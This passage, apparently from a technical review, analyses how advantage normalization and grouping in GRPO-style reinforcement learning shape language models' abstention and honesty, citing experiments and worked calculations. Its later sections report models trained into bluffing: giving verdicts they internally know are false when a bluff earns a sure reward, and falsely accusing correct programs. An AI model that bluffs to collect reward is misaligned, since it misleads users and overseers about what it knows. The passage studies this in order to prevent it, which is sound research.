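Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall accuracy, which it updates after every batch. If a group's mean m is below C, HA-DW treats the question as hard, multiplies the advantages of right answers by e^|m − C| and multiplies those of wrong answers by e^−|m − C|. If the mean is above C, it does the opposite. (A constant scales all the advantages as well.)

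When C is 0.5, HA-DW adds weight to both very hard and very easy questions, much as dividing by σ does. Suppose one answer in eight is right, so that |m − C| is 0.375. HA-DW then multiplies the right answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong answers' by 0.69. Since p × s₊ + (1 − p) × s₋ = 0 on average, right answers account for a share 1 − p of the contrast s₊ − s₋ and wrong answers for a share p. With p at 1/8, the average step is 1.45 × 7/8 + 0.69 × 1/8 ≈ 1.36 times as long as before. The same calculation gives 1.36 for a question with seven right answers in eight. An evenly split group keeps its original step.

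Yang and colleagues added the method to three training methods, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, on three models with three to eight billion parameters. The average score rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five math benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two coding benchmarks. For one model trained with GRPO, the math average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Its score on one benchmark's hard problems rose by 3.4 points, while its score on the easier ones changed little. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed 0.5 still gave a math average of 47.8%, so more than half the gain did not depend on tracking the model's progress.

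These results show that the reweighting helps, but they are weaker evidence that it helps by correcting a bias. The reweighting also changes how much each question counts, and that alone could raise accuracy on hard problems.

### Normalization as a step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by σ as a way to choose a suitable step size for each question. A gradient describes the objective only near the current parameters, so a long step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply but is safe where it is nearly flat. They prove for a simplified model that the objective's curvature for a question is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of the question's reward. The objective is therefore relatively flat for questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and dividing by σ gives those questions longer steps.

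The convergence guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for the mean-centered method as long as the average spread over questions and training steps is below 0.4. The spread of a right-or-wrong reward never exceeds 0.5, so this condition is easy to meet. A stronger assumption is that the gradients of different questions are orthogonal, meaning that learning one question neither helps nor hurts another. Under that assumption, difficulty weights affect only how fast each question improves. If questions share parameters, the weights can also determine which question improves at another's expense. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

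Their experiments suggest that normalization helps when questions differ in difficulty. On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned equally fast with and without it for the first 100 steps. By step 300, normalization was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. A model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a hard training set, in a single run. On a training set the model had already largely solved, the final difference between the methods was within the normal variation between runs. A variant that chose questions in proportion to their spread, and so stopped drawing solved ones, did better on that set.

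The optimizer limits the effect of dividing by σ. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten methods related to GRPO under a common formula. It proves that with AdamW, a version of Adam, and no penalty for drift, multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves training practically unchanged, because the optimizer's rescaling cancels the constant. The rescaling would also cancel most of the general speed-up from dividing by a number below one. It cannot cancel the differences between questions in the same batch, because each question has its own σ.

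Fontana and colleagues also identify two causes of odd behavior in GRPO runs that are unrelated to how it treats easy and hard questions. The first is dividing by each answer's length. If all the answers in a group begin with the same words, their advantages should cancel on those words because they add up to zero. Dividing by length prevents this. If right answers are short and wrong ones long, the shared opening becomes more likely even though it appears in both. Dividing by σ doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies the whole group by one number. The second cause is AdamW's momentum, which can carry an update past the limit set by clipping.

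In a small comparison from October 2026, Hou found little difference between the formulas. Hou trained the one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps with four variants of GRPO, running each twice. One variant was Dr. GRPO, another divided by the group's mean instead of its spread, and the other two changed the length normalization or the baseline. Averaged over two runs, the variants' accuracies on GSM8K ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO.

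Hou concludes that these choices matter little at this scale. However, the training may have been too short to show a difference, since the gap that Ge and colleagues observed, in a different setup, opened only after step 100. Average accuracy can also hide a shift from questions of medium difficulty to hard and easy ones.

### Behaviors found mainly on hard questions

None of these experiments counted abstentions, hedges or refusals, so we can only infer from the formulas how difficulty weighting affects them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. In the earlier toy model with three possible answers, the average push on an answer depends on its reward minus the model's average reward, which here equals the success rate p. For an abstention this is 0 − p, so training discourages abstaining at every success rate above zero, but only weakly on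 hard questions. The table shows how strong this pressure is at different success rates when the share of abstentions is the same, with the pressure at a success rate of 50% set to 1.

| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Dividing by the spread should therefore wear down abstention somewhat faster on hard questions, relative to questions of medium difficulty. In absolute terms it adds more pressure on easy questions, where abstaining is usually a mistake anyway. That pressure could still matter for hard questions if the model treats "I don't know" as a general habit. It would also affect more of the training data over time, as the model learns to solve more questions nearly every time. HA-DW would soften the direct penalty on abstentions in hard groups, because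 it treats them like any other wrong answer there. (A penalty for wrong answers would change the spread itself, so these figures hold only for right-or-wrong rewards.)

The weights make no difference on questions the model never solves. Abstaining would be most useful on these questions, but under this reward no group provides a learning signal, whether it contains eight wrong guesses or eight admissions of ignorance. Apart from the effect of any penalty for drift, the model's tendency to abstain on these questions can change only through what it learns from other questions.

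## What changes when rollouts are pooled by batch, task type or difficulty?

When every answer to a prompt is wrong, comparing those answers only with each other gives them all an advantage of zero. A pool that spans many prompts almost always includes some correct answers, so even answers to questions the model never solves get a nonzero advantage. These advantages add less information than they seem to, because subtracting a pooled average doesn't change the average update as long as the trainer picks the pool without looking at the answer. Dividing by the pooled spread of rewards does change the average update, because it affects how much each type of task counts.

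### The whole batch as the group

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, standardize each reward against the whole batch:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − batch mean) / batch spread

(Before this step, they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.) The formula works with a single answer per prompt, so a trainer can spend the same computation on more prompts. For harder tasks, such as solving math problems with Python tools, they sample several answers per prompt and combine the prompt's own mean with a spread from the batch:

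Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − prompt mean) / batch spread

Here the batch spread is the standard deviation of the centered rewards, Rᵢ minus the prompt mean, across the batch.

Dividing by the spread of a prompt's own rewards discards the size of the differences between them. If one answer scores 0.701 and the other seven score 0.700, the first gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven wrong ones. When the scores come from a learned reward model, a difference that small may be pure noise. Dividing by the batch's spread keeps such a difference small. Hu and colleagues object to the prompt's spread partly because it approaches zero when a prompt's answers get similar rewards, which they say makes the advantage explode, but a standardized advantage in a group of G answers never exceeds √(G − 1).

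They also argue that a model trained to beat its own other answers can overfit to its training prompts. In one experiment, they trained models on only 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tested them on the 2025 edition. The GRPO model reached 95% on the training problems, but on the new ones it scored 0% with one attempt and 0.4% with sixteen. A model whose rewards were normalized with the batch's mean and spread reached 71% on the training problems, and on the new ones it scored 2.5% with one attempt and 40% with sixteen. The second model had also fitted its training problems less closely, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wider group or the weaker fit made the difference.

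*Part I* recommends rewards of −1 and 1 with whole-batch standardization, and found that the method's performance depended on the reward scale. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the formula, because replacing rewards of 0 and 1 with −1 and 1 leaves every standardized advantage unchanged. In REINFORCE++, the drift penalty could explain the difference in performance, because it counts half as much when the rewards are twice as far apart.

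### Two tasks in one batch

Suppose a batch has equal numbers of rollouts from two tasks. One task is mathematics, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the model solves each question 75% of the time. The other is scored with an honesty rubric, where a candid answer earns 0.5 and a bluff earns 0.3, and the model gives each half the time.

The batch's mean reward is (0.75 + 0.4)/2 = 0.575. The variance of its rewards is the average variance within the tasks, (0.1875 + 0.01)/2 = 0.0988, plus the variance between the task means, 0.175² = 0.0306. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.36.

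| Method | Candid answer | Bluff | Gap in honesty | Gap in mathematics | Honesty step ÷ mathematics step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean, no scaling | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Batch mean and batch spread | −0.21 | −0.76 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 0.27 |
| Prompt mean, batch spread | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0.64 | 3.18 | 0.27 |
| Prompt mean and prompt spread | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.15 |

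When the baseline is the batch's mean, even candid answers have a negative advantage, because the typical math reward is higher than any reward the rubric gives. This is harmless on average, as it was for the hard question's abstentions earlier. In a softmax between candor and bluffing, the average push on candor is a quarter of the gap between their rewards, or about +0.14, so the model still becomes more candid.

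The gap matters more than the sign. The last column compares the multipliers on the two tasks' updates. Each multiplier is the task's gap times the shares of the two kinds of answer (0.5 × 0.5 for honesty, 0.75 × 0.25 for mathematics). Honesty gets about a quarter of the weight of mathematics when both tasks share one spread, but slightly more weight than mathematics when each prompt has its own spread.

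Whether the smaller weight is a flaw depends on whether the designer intended the reward gap between candor and bluffing to be only 0.2. If candor was meant to matter a fifth as much as a right answer, scaling by a shared spread preserves that ratio, while scaling by the prompt's own spread does not. But if the rubric's range is narrow by accident, a shared spread makes the weight on honesty depend on that accident.

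The ratio under a shared spread also rises during training, from 0.27 to 1.05 by the time the model solves 95% of the math questions, because few wrong answers are left to learn from. Honesty therefore has the least influence while the model still has a lot of math to learn.

A low weight would matter less if training on one task also improved the other, as sometimes happens. *Magistral* (2025), which describes how the AI company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, reports that training a 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics raised its score on a coding benchmark from 22.7% to 38.3%. Honesty may not benefit in the same way, since the models that Gao and colleagues rewarded only for right answers stopped abstaining altogether.

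### Grouping by task or difficulty

A trainer can also compute the mean and the spread separately for each task:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − task mean) / task spread

In the example, using the task's mean and spread gives the same advantages as using the prompt's own, because all the questions in a task are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves half of the math questions and solves the other half 50% of the time. The task's mean is still 0.75 and its spread 0.43. The trainer divides by 0.43 for every math question, so it still maximizes average accuracy within mathematics. Grouping by task therefore corrects for different reward scales across tasks without adding weight to very easy or very hard questions.

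Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, balance tasks differently. They keep the prompt group and multiply its rewards by two weights:

Aᵢ = domain weight × difficulty weight × (Rᵢ − prompt mean)

The domain weight that worked best was log(1 + 1/q), where q is the domain's share of the training prompts. In the skewed training sets, one domain had 75% of the prompts and three others had about 8.3% each. The weight is 0.85 for the large domain and 2.57 for a small one, so the large domain's total weight is about three times a small domain's instead of nine times. This weighting would not change the balance in the two-task example, where both tasks are equally common, because it corrects for the number of prompts in a domain and not for the scale of their rewards.

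The difficulty weight is 1/m, where m is the share of correct answers in the group (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). Zhou and colleagues say this prioritizes prompts on which the model is uncertain. But an evenly split group gets a weight of 2, while a group with one correct answer out of eight gets 8, even if the seven wrong answers are identical.

In a large group, the weight multiplies the gradient of the success rate p by 1/p, which gives the gradient of log p. When everything except a right answer earns 0, the average push against abstaining is normally proportional to p, so it is weak on hard questions. Multiplying by 1/p makes it equally strong at every success rate. In groups of eight, the push is still weaker on hard questions, because more of those groups contain no right answer and so produce no gradient. At a success rate of 5%, the push is about 30% as strong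 as at 50%, compared with 13% for GRPO and 10% for Dr. GRPO. A weight meant to help the model learn hard questions would therefore also make it stop answering "I don't know" to those questions faster.

Zhou and colleagues tested DISCO on sentiment classification, mathematics, factual questions and science questions. Across four skewed training sets, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 46.2% with GRPO and 47.8% with DISCO. DISCO also drops the division by the spread of rewards, so we can't attribute the gain to the domain weight alone. Both the reward and the tests count only exact matches, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong guess and the results don't measure honesty.

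Grouping by difficulty band would pool prompts that had similar success rates in earlier batches. For right-or-wrong rewards, the band gives a steadier estimate of the spread than eight answers can. At a success rate of 5%, the spread is about 0.22, so a right answer gets +4.4, whereas the only right answer in a prompt group of eight gets +2.65. The trainer would come closer to the strong weighting of hard and easy questions that GRPO has only in very large groups.

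Bands based on average reward can still mix tasks with unequal reward scales. The honesty task averages 0.4, so it would share a band with math questions that the model solves 40% of the time. With equal numbers of both, the pooled spread is 0.35 and the gap between candor and bluffing is 0.57, almost the same as with the whole batch.

### Grouping answers by their structure

An agent with a search engine may search five times before answering, or not at all. To compare like with like, a trainer could judge each rollout only against rollouts with the same number of searches. But the baseline would then depend on the rollout being judged, so the theorem that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged would no longer apply.

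Write P(s) for the probability that an answer has structure s, and m(s) for the average reward of such answers. The expected reward is the sum of P(s) × m(s), and its gradient has two parts:

Σ P(s) ∇m(s) + Σ m(s) ∇P(s)

The first part improves the answers within each structure, and the second makes the better structures more common. Subtracting m(s) from the reward of every answer with structure s removes exactly the second part, because the average of ∇log π(y) over all answers, with answers of other structures counted as zero, is ∇P(s). The model then improves its answers within each structure but gets no signal about which structure to choose.

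This would be especially damaging if "I don't know" counted as a structure. Take the hard question from the earlier example, with one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. The abstentions would be compared only with each other, so both would get an advantage of zero. The six attempts have a mean reward of −0.67, so the right answer would get +1.67 and each wrong one −0.33, and these advantages also sum to zero. In the toy model, the total push toward abstaining falls from +1 to 0. The model would learn to attempt the question better, but it wouldn't learn to abstain instead. A trainer could restore part of the incentive to abstain by mixing in the ordinary advantage from the whole prompt group.

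### Blends, running averages and critics

A prompt's mean is noisy when it comes from only a few answers. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that for a question with a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the average of the other rollouts is 0.19 with eight answers per group and still 0.13 with sixteen. The batch's mean has little noise, but it is wrong for any prompt that is unusually easy or hard. A blend can be more accurate than either:

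baseline = (1 − w) × prompt mean + w × batch mean

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The best w is the noise variance of the prompt mean divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of success rates across prompts. If success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance is 0.09 across prompts and averages 0.16 within them. With four answers per prompt, the average of the other three has a noise variance of 0.053, so w should be about 0.37. With eight answers, it falls to 0.20. If both means leave out the rollout's own reward, blending them changes the noise in the update but not its average.

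A running average of a prompt's past rewards can replace the group altogether. The trainer might multiply the old average by 0.9 and add 0.1 times the new reward each time the prompt comes up. Since a single new answer is enough, there are no silent groups. The average lags behind a model that is improving, so most new answers look better than they should. This too cancels on average, but Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments suggest that a low baseline can lock in whatever the model happens to try first. (HA-DW also uses past results, but it tracks the model's overall accuracy instead of each prompt's.)

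In one variant of their method, Ge and colleagues instead use per-prompt records to choose questions by their spread. Each question starts with an estimated spread of 0.5, the highest possible, and the trainer updates the estimate in the same 0.9-to-0.1 proportion.

A critic needs no group or record for the individual prompt, because it learns to predict the reward from the text so far. Its prediction can change partway through an answer. With Wei and colleagues' rewards of +1, 0 and −1, suppose the critic predicts −0.5 at the start of a question and −0.8 after a page of failed reasoning. If the model then writes "I don't know", the first token of the reasoning gets an advantage of +0.5 and the admission gets +0.8. A wrong guess at the same point would get −0.2. With a prompt group, the reasoning and the admission would get the same advantage.

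A poorly trained critic can do worse than a group mean, so Venkatraman and colleagues blend the two in a method called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other rollouts + ρ × critic's prediction

Training starts with ρ at zero. After each batch, the trainer finds the ρ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and uses a smoothed version of it for the next batch. In tests with four-billion-parameter models, TETHER earned more reward than the critic alone on all four tasks. Compared with the group mean, it did better on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, about equally well on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku. The comparison with the group mean did not adjust for the extra computation the critic requires.

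### Comparisons in training runs

Most experiments subtract the prompt's mean reward and vary only the spread they divide by. *Magistral* reports no significant difference in test scores or answer lengths between dividing by the spread of a minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update), dividing by the prompt's spread, and not dividing at all. Mistral's selection of training problems may be part of the reason. It removed problems that its models never solved or solved too easily, which helped cut the math set from 699,000 problems to 38,000. The remaining problems are closer in difficulty, so their spreads are more similar and the choice of spread makes less difference.

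*Part I* trained base models with four and eight billion parameters on easy and hard sets of 5,000 math problems each. It found that dividing advantages by the spread of rewards across the batch worked better than dividing by the spread within each prompt's rollouts. On the easy set, however, the batch's spread shrank as the model came to solve nearly every problem, so dividing by it enlarged every advantage, and training became unstable. Removing the division helped there but made little difference on the hard set.

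In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) study whether each training update is guaranteed to leave an agent that takes several turns to finish a task at least as good as before. They prove that dividing by the spread of each prompt's rewards can break this guarantee for updates that use PPO's clipping, because the factor differs from prompt to prompt. Using a single factor for the whole batch preserves the guarantee.

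Training may still succeed without a guarantee. The table compares results on two tests of tool use, AppWorld and BFCL v4, with those of Ge and colleagues in mathematics. All the methods subtract the prompt's mean reward.

| Experiment | No scaling | Prompt spread | Batch spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, easy questions | 95.1% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, hard questions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
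| Ge and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, mostly solved questions | 86.1% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| *SeeUPO*, AppWorld | 39.9% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| *SeeUPO*, BFCL v4 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 58.0% |

The two kinds of scaling performed almost equally well on the agent tasks, even though only one has the guarantee. Training without scaling also has the guarantee but did far worse on AppWorld.

In the smaller math model, scaling by the prompt's spread scored one to two points higher than scaling by the batch's, the opposite of the result in *Part I*. The two studies used different models and data. Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for unscaled training, but they report similar results when each method had its own best rate.

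These runs measured accuracy or task completion, and none mixed an honesty rubric with mathematics. The choice of spread can probably matter more in such a mixture than these runs suggest. Ge and colleagues point out that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the prompt's spread multiplies the advantages by between 2 and 3, so it can favor one active question over another by a factor of at most 1.5. In the two-task example, it multiplies the honesty advantages by 10 and the math advantages by 2.3, which favors honesty by a factor of 4.3.

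## When does a group favor "I don't know" or a bluff over a real attempt?

A right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so no choice of comparison group can make training favor "I don't know" over a wrong guess.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on mathematics problems that have no answer. They trained four small models with PPO, which uses a critic instead of a group, so their results come from the reward, not grouping. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

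They then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a fact the solution needs, and rewarded only "I don't know" on these. The same model now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. A smaller model specialized in mathematics hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

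The Qwen model's abstention rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%, although it had trained only on mathematics. That could reflect a better ability to recognize which questions it can answer, or a general reluctance to answer factual questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all of its answerable test questions were mathematical. The method also requires knowing in advance which problems have no answer. If a problem has an answer but the model can't find it, abstaining still gets no reward.

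### A sure payoff against an uncertain one

If abstaining instead earns some reward on every question, the model can choose between that guaranteed reward and an attempt that would earn more but may fail. A bluff that no test can detect also guarantees a reward, and Bottman and Oblomkov analyze both cases with the same calculation.

In a group of n answers to one prompt, let k answers take the sure payoff b. The other n − k are attempts, which earn r with probability p and 0 otherwise. The formula given earlier for a behavior's mean-centered advantage then gives, on average:

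sure payoff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)  attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

On average, every group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favors the attempt when pr is greater than b, and the sure payoff when pr is smaller. The mix of answers changes only how strongly the group favors one over the other. A whole-batch mean would favor the same answer on average, because the direction depends on which expected reward is larger.

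How often the model makes an attempt still affects how quickly its behavior shifts. If it makes an attempt with probability h, the average push is proportional to h(1 − h), which is largest when h is 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as either behavior takes over.

### The break-even penalty

Many abstention rewards pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three leaves every advantage unchanged and gives payoffs of 1 + λ, λ and 0. The sure payoff is now b = λ and the attempt pays r = 1 + λ, so attempting wins when

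p(1 + λ) > λ, or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify an input. Solving for the penalty gives a break-even value of p/(1 − p). (Dividing advantages by the group's spread moves the threshold.)

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on GSM8K with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. When it answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties:

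| Penalty | Accuracy needed to justify answering | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.93, slightly above break-even, because its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering.

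Ideally, a model would apply Chow's threshold to each question separately. But at the harshest penalty, this model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Abstention acted like a general habit, and whether it spread depended on the model's average accuracy. The model was somewhat selective at a penalty of 2.93, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times in eight and on 1% of the others.

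### Seven tests of the threshold

The other experiments instead give the sure payoff to a bluff. In the programming task described earlier, a verdict of "correct" earns b without being checked, and a verdict of "buggy" earns r if it comes with an input on which the program fails. In the logic task, claiming that a statement follows from the given rules earns b even without a valid proof. If the statement doesn't follow, the honest verdict must come with a list of everything that does, which a program can check.

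Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning as the share of attempts that passed the check, then trained at various values of pr/b. They counted a run as surviving if, after training, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the test items where a bluff was possible, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. For GSM8K, a run survived if the model kept answering. The predicted threshold is 1 in every row.

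| Condition | p | Nearest ratio where every run collapsed | Nearest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
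| Abstention on GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The prediction uses only a success rate measured beforehand, with nothing fitted to the outcomes. But most entries come from a single run, and for the two programming models the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

The extra training is a more direct test because it changes p within one model. With r/b fixed at 1.39, none of the three runs that started from the original three-level logic model survived, where pr/b was 0.92. After the extra training raised pr/b to 1.07, all three runs survived.

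### Carry-over between correct and buggy programs

The simple rule covers only prompts where a bluff is possible. In the programming task, half of the training prompts show correct programs, for which "correct" is the right verdict and "buggy" earns nothing. Groups on these prompts make the model more likely to answer "correct", and this effect carries over to buggy programs because the model uses the same verdict for both.

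To include this effect, let W_t be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, where h is the probability of the verdict "buggy", and let W_o be the same sum over the correct ones. Let c be the amount by which "correct" outearns "buggy" on a correct program, and let s be the carry-over: how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on buggy programs. The net push toward honesty on a buggy program is then proportional to

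W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Dividing by W_t b shows that honesty rises only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b)

Bottman and Oblomkov measured W_o/W_t at 1.04 and s at 0.89 for the Qwen coding model. Since c equals b in this task, these values give a κ of about 0.92. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if the plain ratio pr/b exceeds about 2.1.

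Between 1 and 2.1, the model should first become less honest. It soon learns to call nearly all correct programs correct, and their groups then provide little training signal. W_o and κ then fall, and honesty can recover if the model still makes some attempts. The table shows how the Qwen model's verdicts changed. Before training, it recognized 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones.

| Training prompts | pr/b | Buggy programs recognized, step 10 | Buggy programs recognized, end | Correct programs recognized, end |
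|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Both kinds | 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| Both kinds | 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| Both kinds | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Buggy only | 1.25 | 92% | 100% | 0% |

At a ratio of 1.25, recognition of buggy programs fell to zero by step 30 and began to recover only after step 60. A developer who had stopped at step 40 would have concluded that the reward taught bluffing. Removing the correct programs prevented this drop, but after 30 steps the model called every program buggy.

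Carry-over also works in the opposite direction. If the reward for finding bugs is high enough, the push toward "buggy" spreads to correct programs faster than their own groups can resist it. Write s′ for the carry-over from buggy programs to correct ones. The spread then wins when

p̃r/b > 1 + W_o c/(s′W_t b)

For both programming models, this ceiling lies at a plain ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. At a ratio of 2, they recognized about as many correct programs after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model recognized 45% of correct programs and the Phi model 52%. Neither model was ever rewarded for calling a correct program buggy, so the behavior must have spread from prompts where "buggy" was the right answer.

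On a test set with equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, the Qwen model's overall accuracy rose from 73% before training to 76.5% at a ratio of 2, but fell to 69% at a ratio of 3. The ratio of 3 would have looked like the better choice if only honesty on buggy programs had been logged.

The ceiling is only slightly above 2.1, the ratio at which honesty rises immediately, so almost no ratio avoids both the early dip and the false accusations in these models. In the two-level logic task, the right verdict on the other class of prompts earns more than b, so the ceiling is near 4, above every ratio in the experiment.

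### A checker against a lottery

Honesty survived in some runs even though their ratio started below 1. On average, training in these runs favors the bluff, but a group can still reward good attempts over bad ones. In one of the logic runs, a bluff got a reward of b = 0.6, a valid attempt got r = 0.621, and the probability that an attempt was valid was p = 0.77. A group with two bluffs and six attempts then has an expected mean reward of about 0.51. Relative to that mean, a bluff gets +0.09, a valid attempt +0.11 and a failed attempt −0.51. Training makes attempts rarer but improves the ones that remain. Honesty recovers if p rises above b/r before the attempts run out.

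To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the attempt was valid. The checker and the lottery gave the same expected reward at the start, but under the lottery a better attempt received no more than a worse one.

In nine matched pairs of logic runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived, two were undecided and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, the four runs with the checker fell to 6–48% honest, then recovered to 68–85%. Their success rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to bring the ratio above 1.

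A rising success rate could also mean that the model had stopped attempting problems it found hard. A comparison of its attempts with the original model's attempts on the same problems showed that skipping hard problems explained about 1 point of a 12-point gain.

The checker does not lower the threshold by much. Before the three-level task was run at a ratio of 0.92, each checked run was predicted to have a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and every lottery run was predicted to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

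The collapsed models do appear to be bluffing. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier that used the two-level model's internal activations to tell whether a statement followed from the rules. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't at least 92% of the time. Training had changed the models' verdicts, but the distinction was still present in their activations.

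### Generous, then cut

If training can raise p, a developer could start with a high ratio and lower it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training under a checker with pr/b above 1, then cutting the ratio once the model's success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the new payoffs. The model's verdicts on the other class of prompts also have time to settle before the cut, so it should not cause an early dip.

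The two-level logic model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95, measured with the original p. The model's success rate had risen to 0.87, so its actual ratio after the cut was 1.06, and the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. When the generous phase used the lottery instead, the success rate did not improve, and after the same cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

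For the three-level model, the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence. After the ratio dropped, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The three runs that trained at the lower ratio from the start fell to 4% to 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%. The runs with the generous phase trained for 200 more steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the schedule is the best use of a fixed number of training steps.

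The schedule would be most useful for the programming models, where a permanently high ratio causes false accusations, but nobody has reported trying it there. The logic task has a simpler remedy because a program can check both verdicts. Rewarding only verdicts with valid evidence kept the models at least 90% honest throughout.

All these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 30 to 200 steps. The theory is a first-order approximation that replaces the carry-over between individual prompts with class averages. It may fail in larger models that separate the two kinds of prompt more clearly.

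### When the penalty equals the reward

The reward in Wei and colleagues' *TruthRL* has a penalty of 1, so Chow's threshold is 50%. Gao and colleagues tested the same reward and found that models quickly learned to abstain, sometimes on every question. They call this the abstention trap and attribute it to the many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always has a positive advantage.

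Those groups were common because the models were usually wrong. The next table compares each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer before training with how often it abstained after training. Both columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. CRAG is a set of factual questions that the model can answer with or without retrieved documents.

| Model and test | Accuracy when answering, before | Abstentions after |
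|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 41% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% |

Models that started further below 50% generally abstained more, as the rule suggests, even though both teams divided advantages by the group's spread. The models were also selective about when they abstained. Wei and colleagues' Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time on CRAG questions that almost no method could answer.

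A model that abstains heavily is stuck in a poor policy only if it could have learned to earn more reward by answering. Trained with a right-or-wrong reward, Llama reached 56% accuracy on NaturalQuestions, so if it had learned the answers first, it would have earned more by continuing to answer than by abstaining. Qwen reached only 37%. At that accuracy, answering every question would still have lost more reward in penalties than it gained, so abstaining on most questions was close to the best policy when wrong answers are penalized.

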